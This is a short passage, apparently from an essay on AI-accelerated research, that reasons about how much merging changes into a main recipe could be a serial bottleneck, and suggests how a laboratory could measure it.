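This puts a loose limit on how serial merging can have been. If each research cycle still produces the same gain, and research now goes twice as fast, the steps that did not speed up took at most half of the old cycle. At 1.3 times the speed, they could have taken up to 77%, and at three times, up to a third. Merging may also have become faster, since AI can help with it. A bottleneck that took a quarter of the old cycle would be easy to miss at twice the speed, but it would keep research from ever exceeding four times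 the old speed.

A laboratory could measure directly whether merging is a bottleneck by recording when each change passes its separate test and when it enters the main recipe. If AI agents produced many more successful changes and the number waiting to be merged kept growing, merging would be holding research back. If few changes were waiting and research still did not speed up, something other than merging would have to be limiting it.
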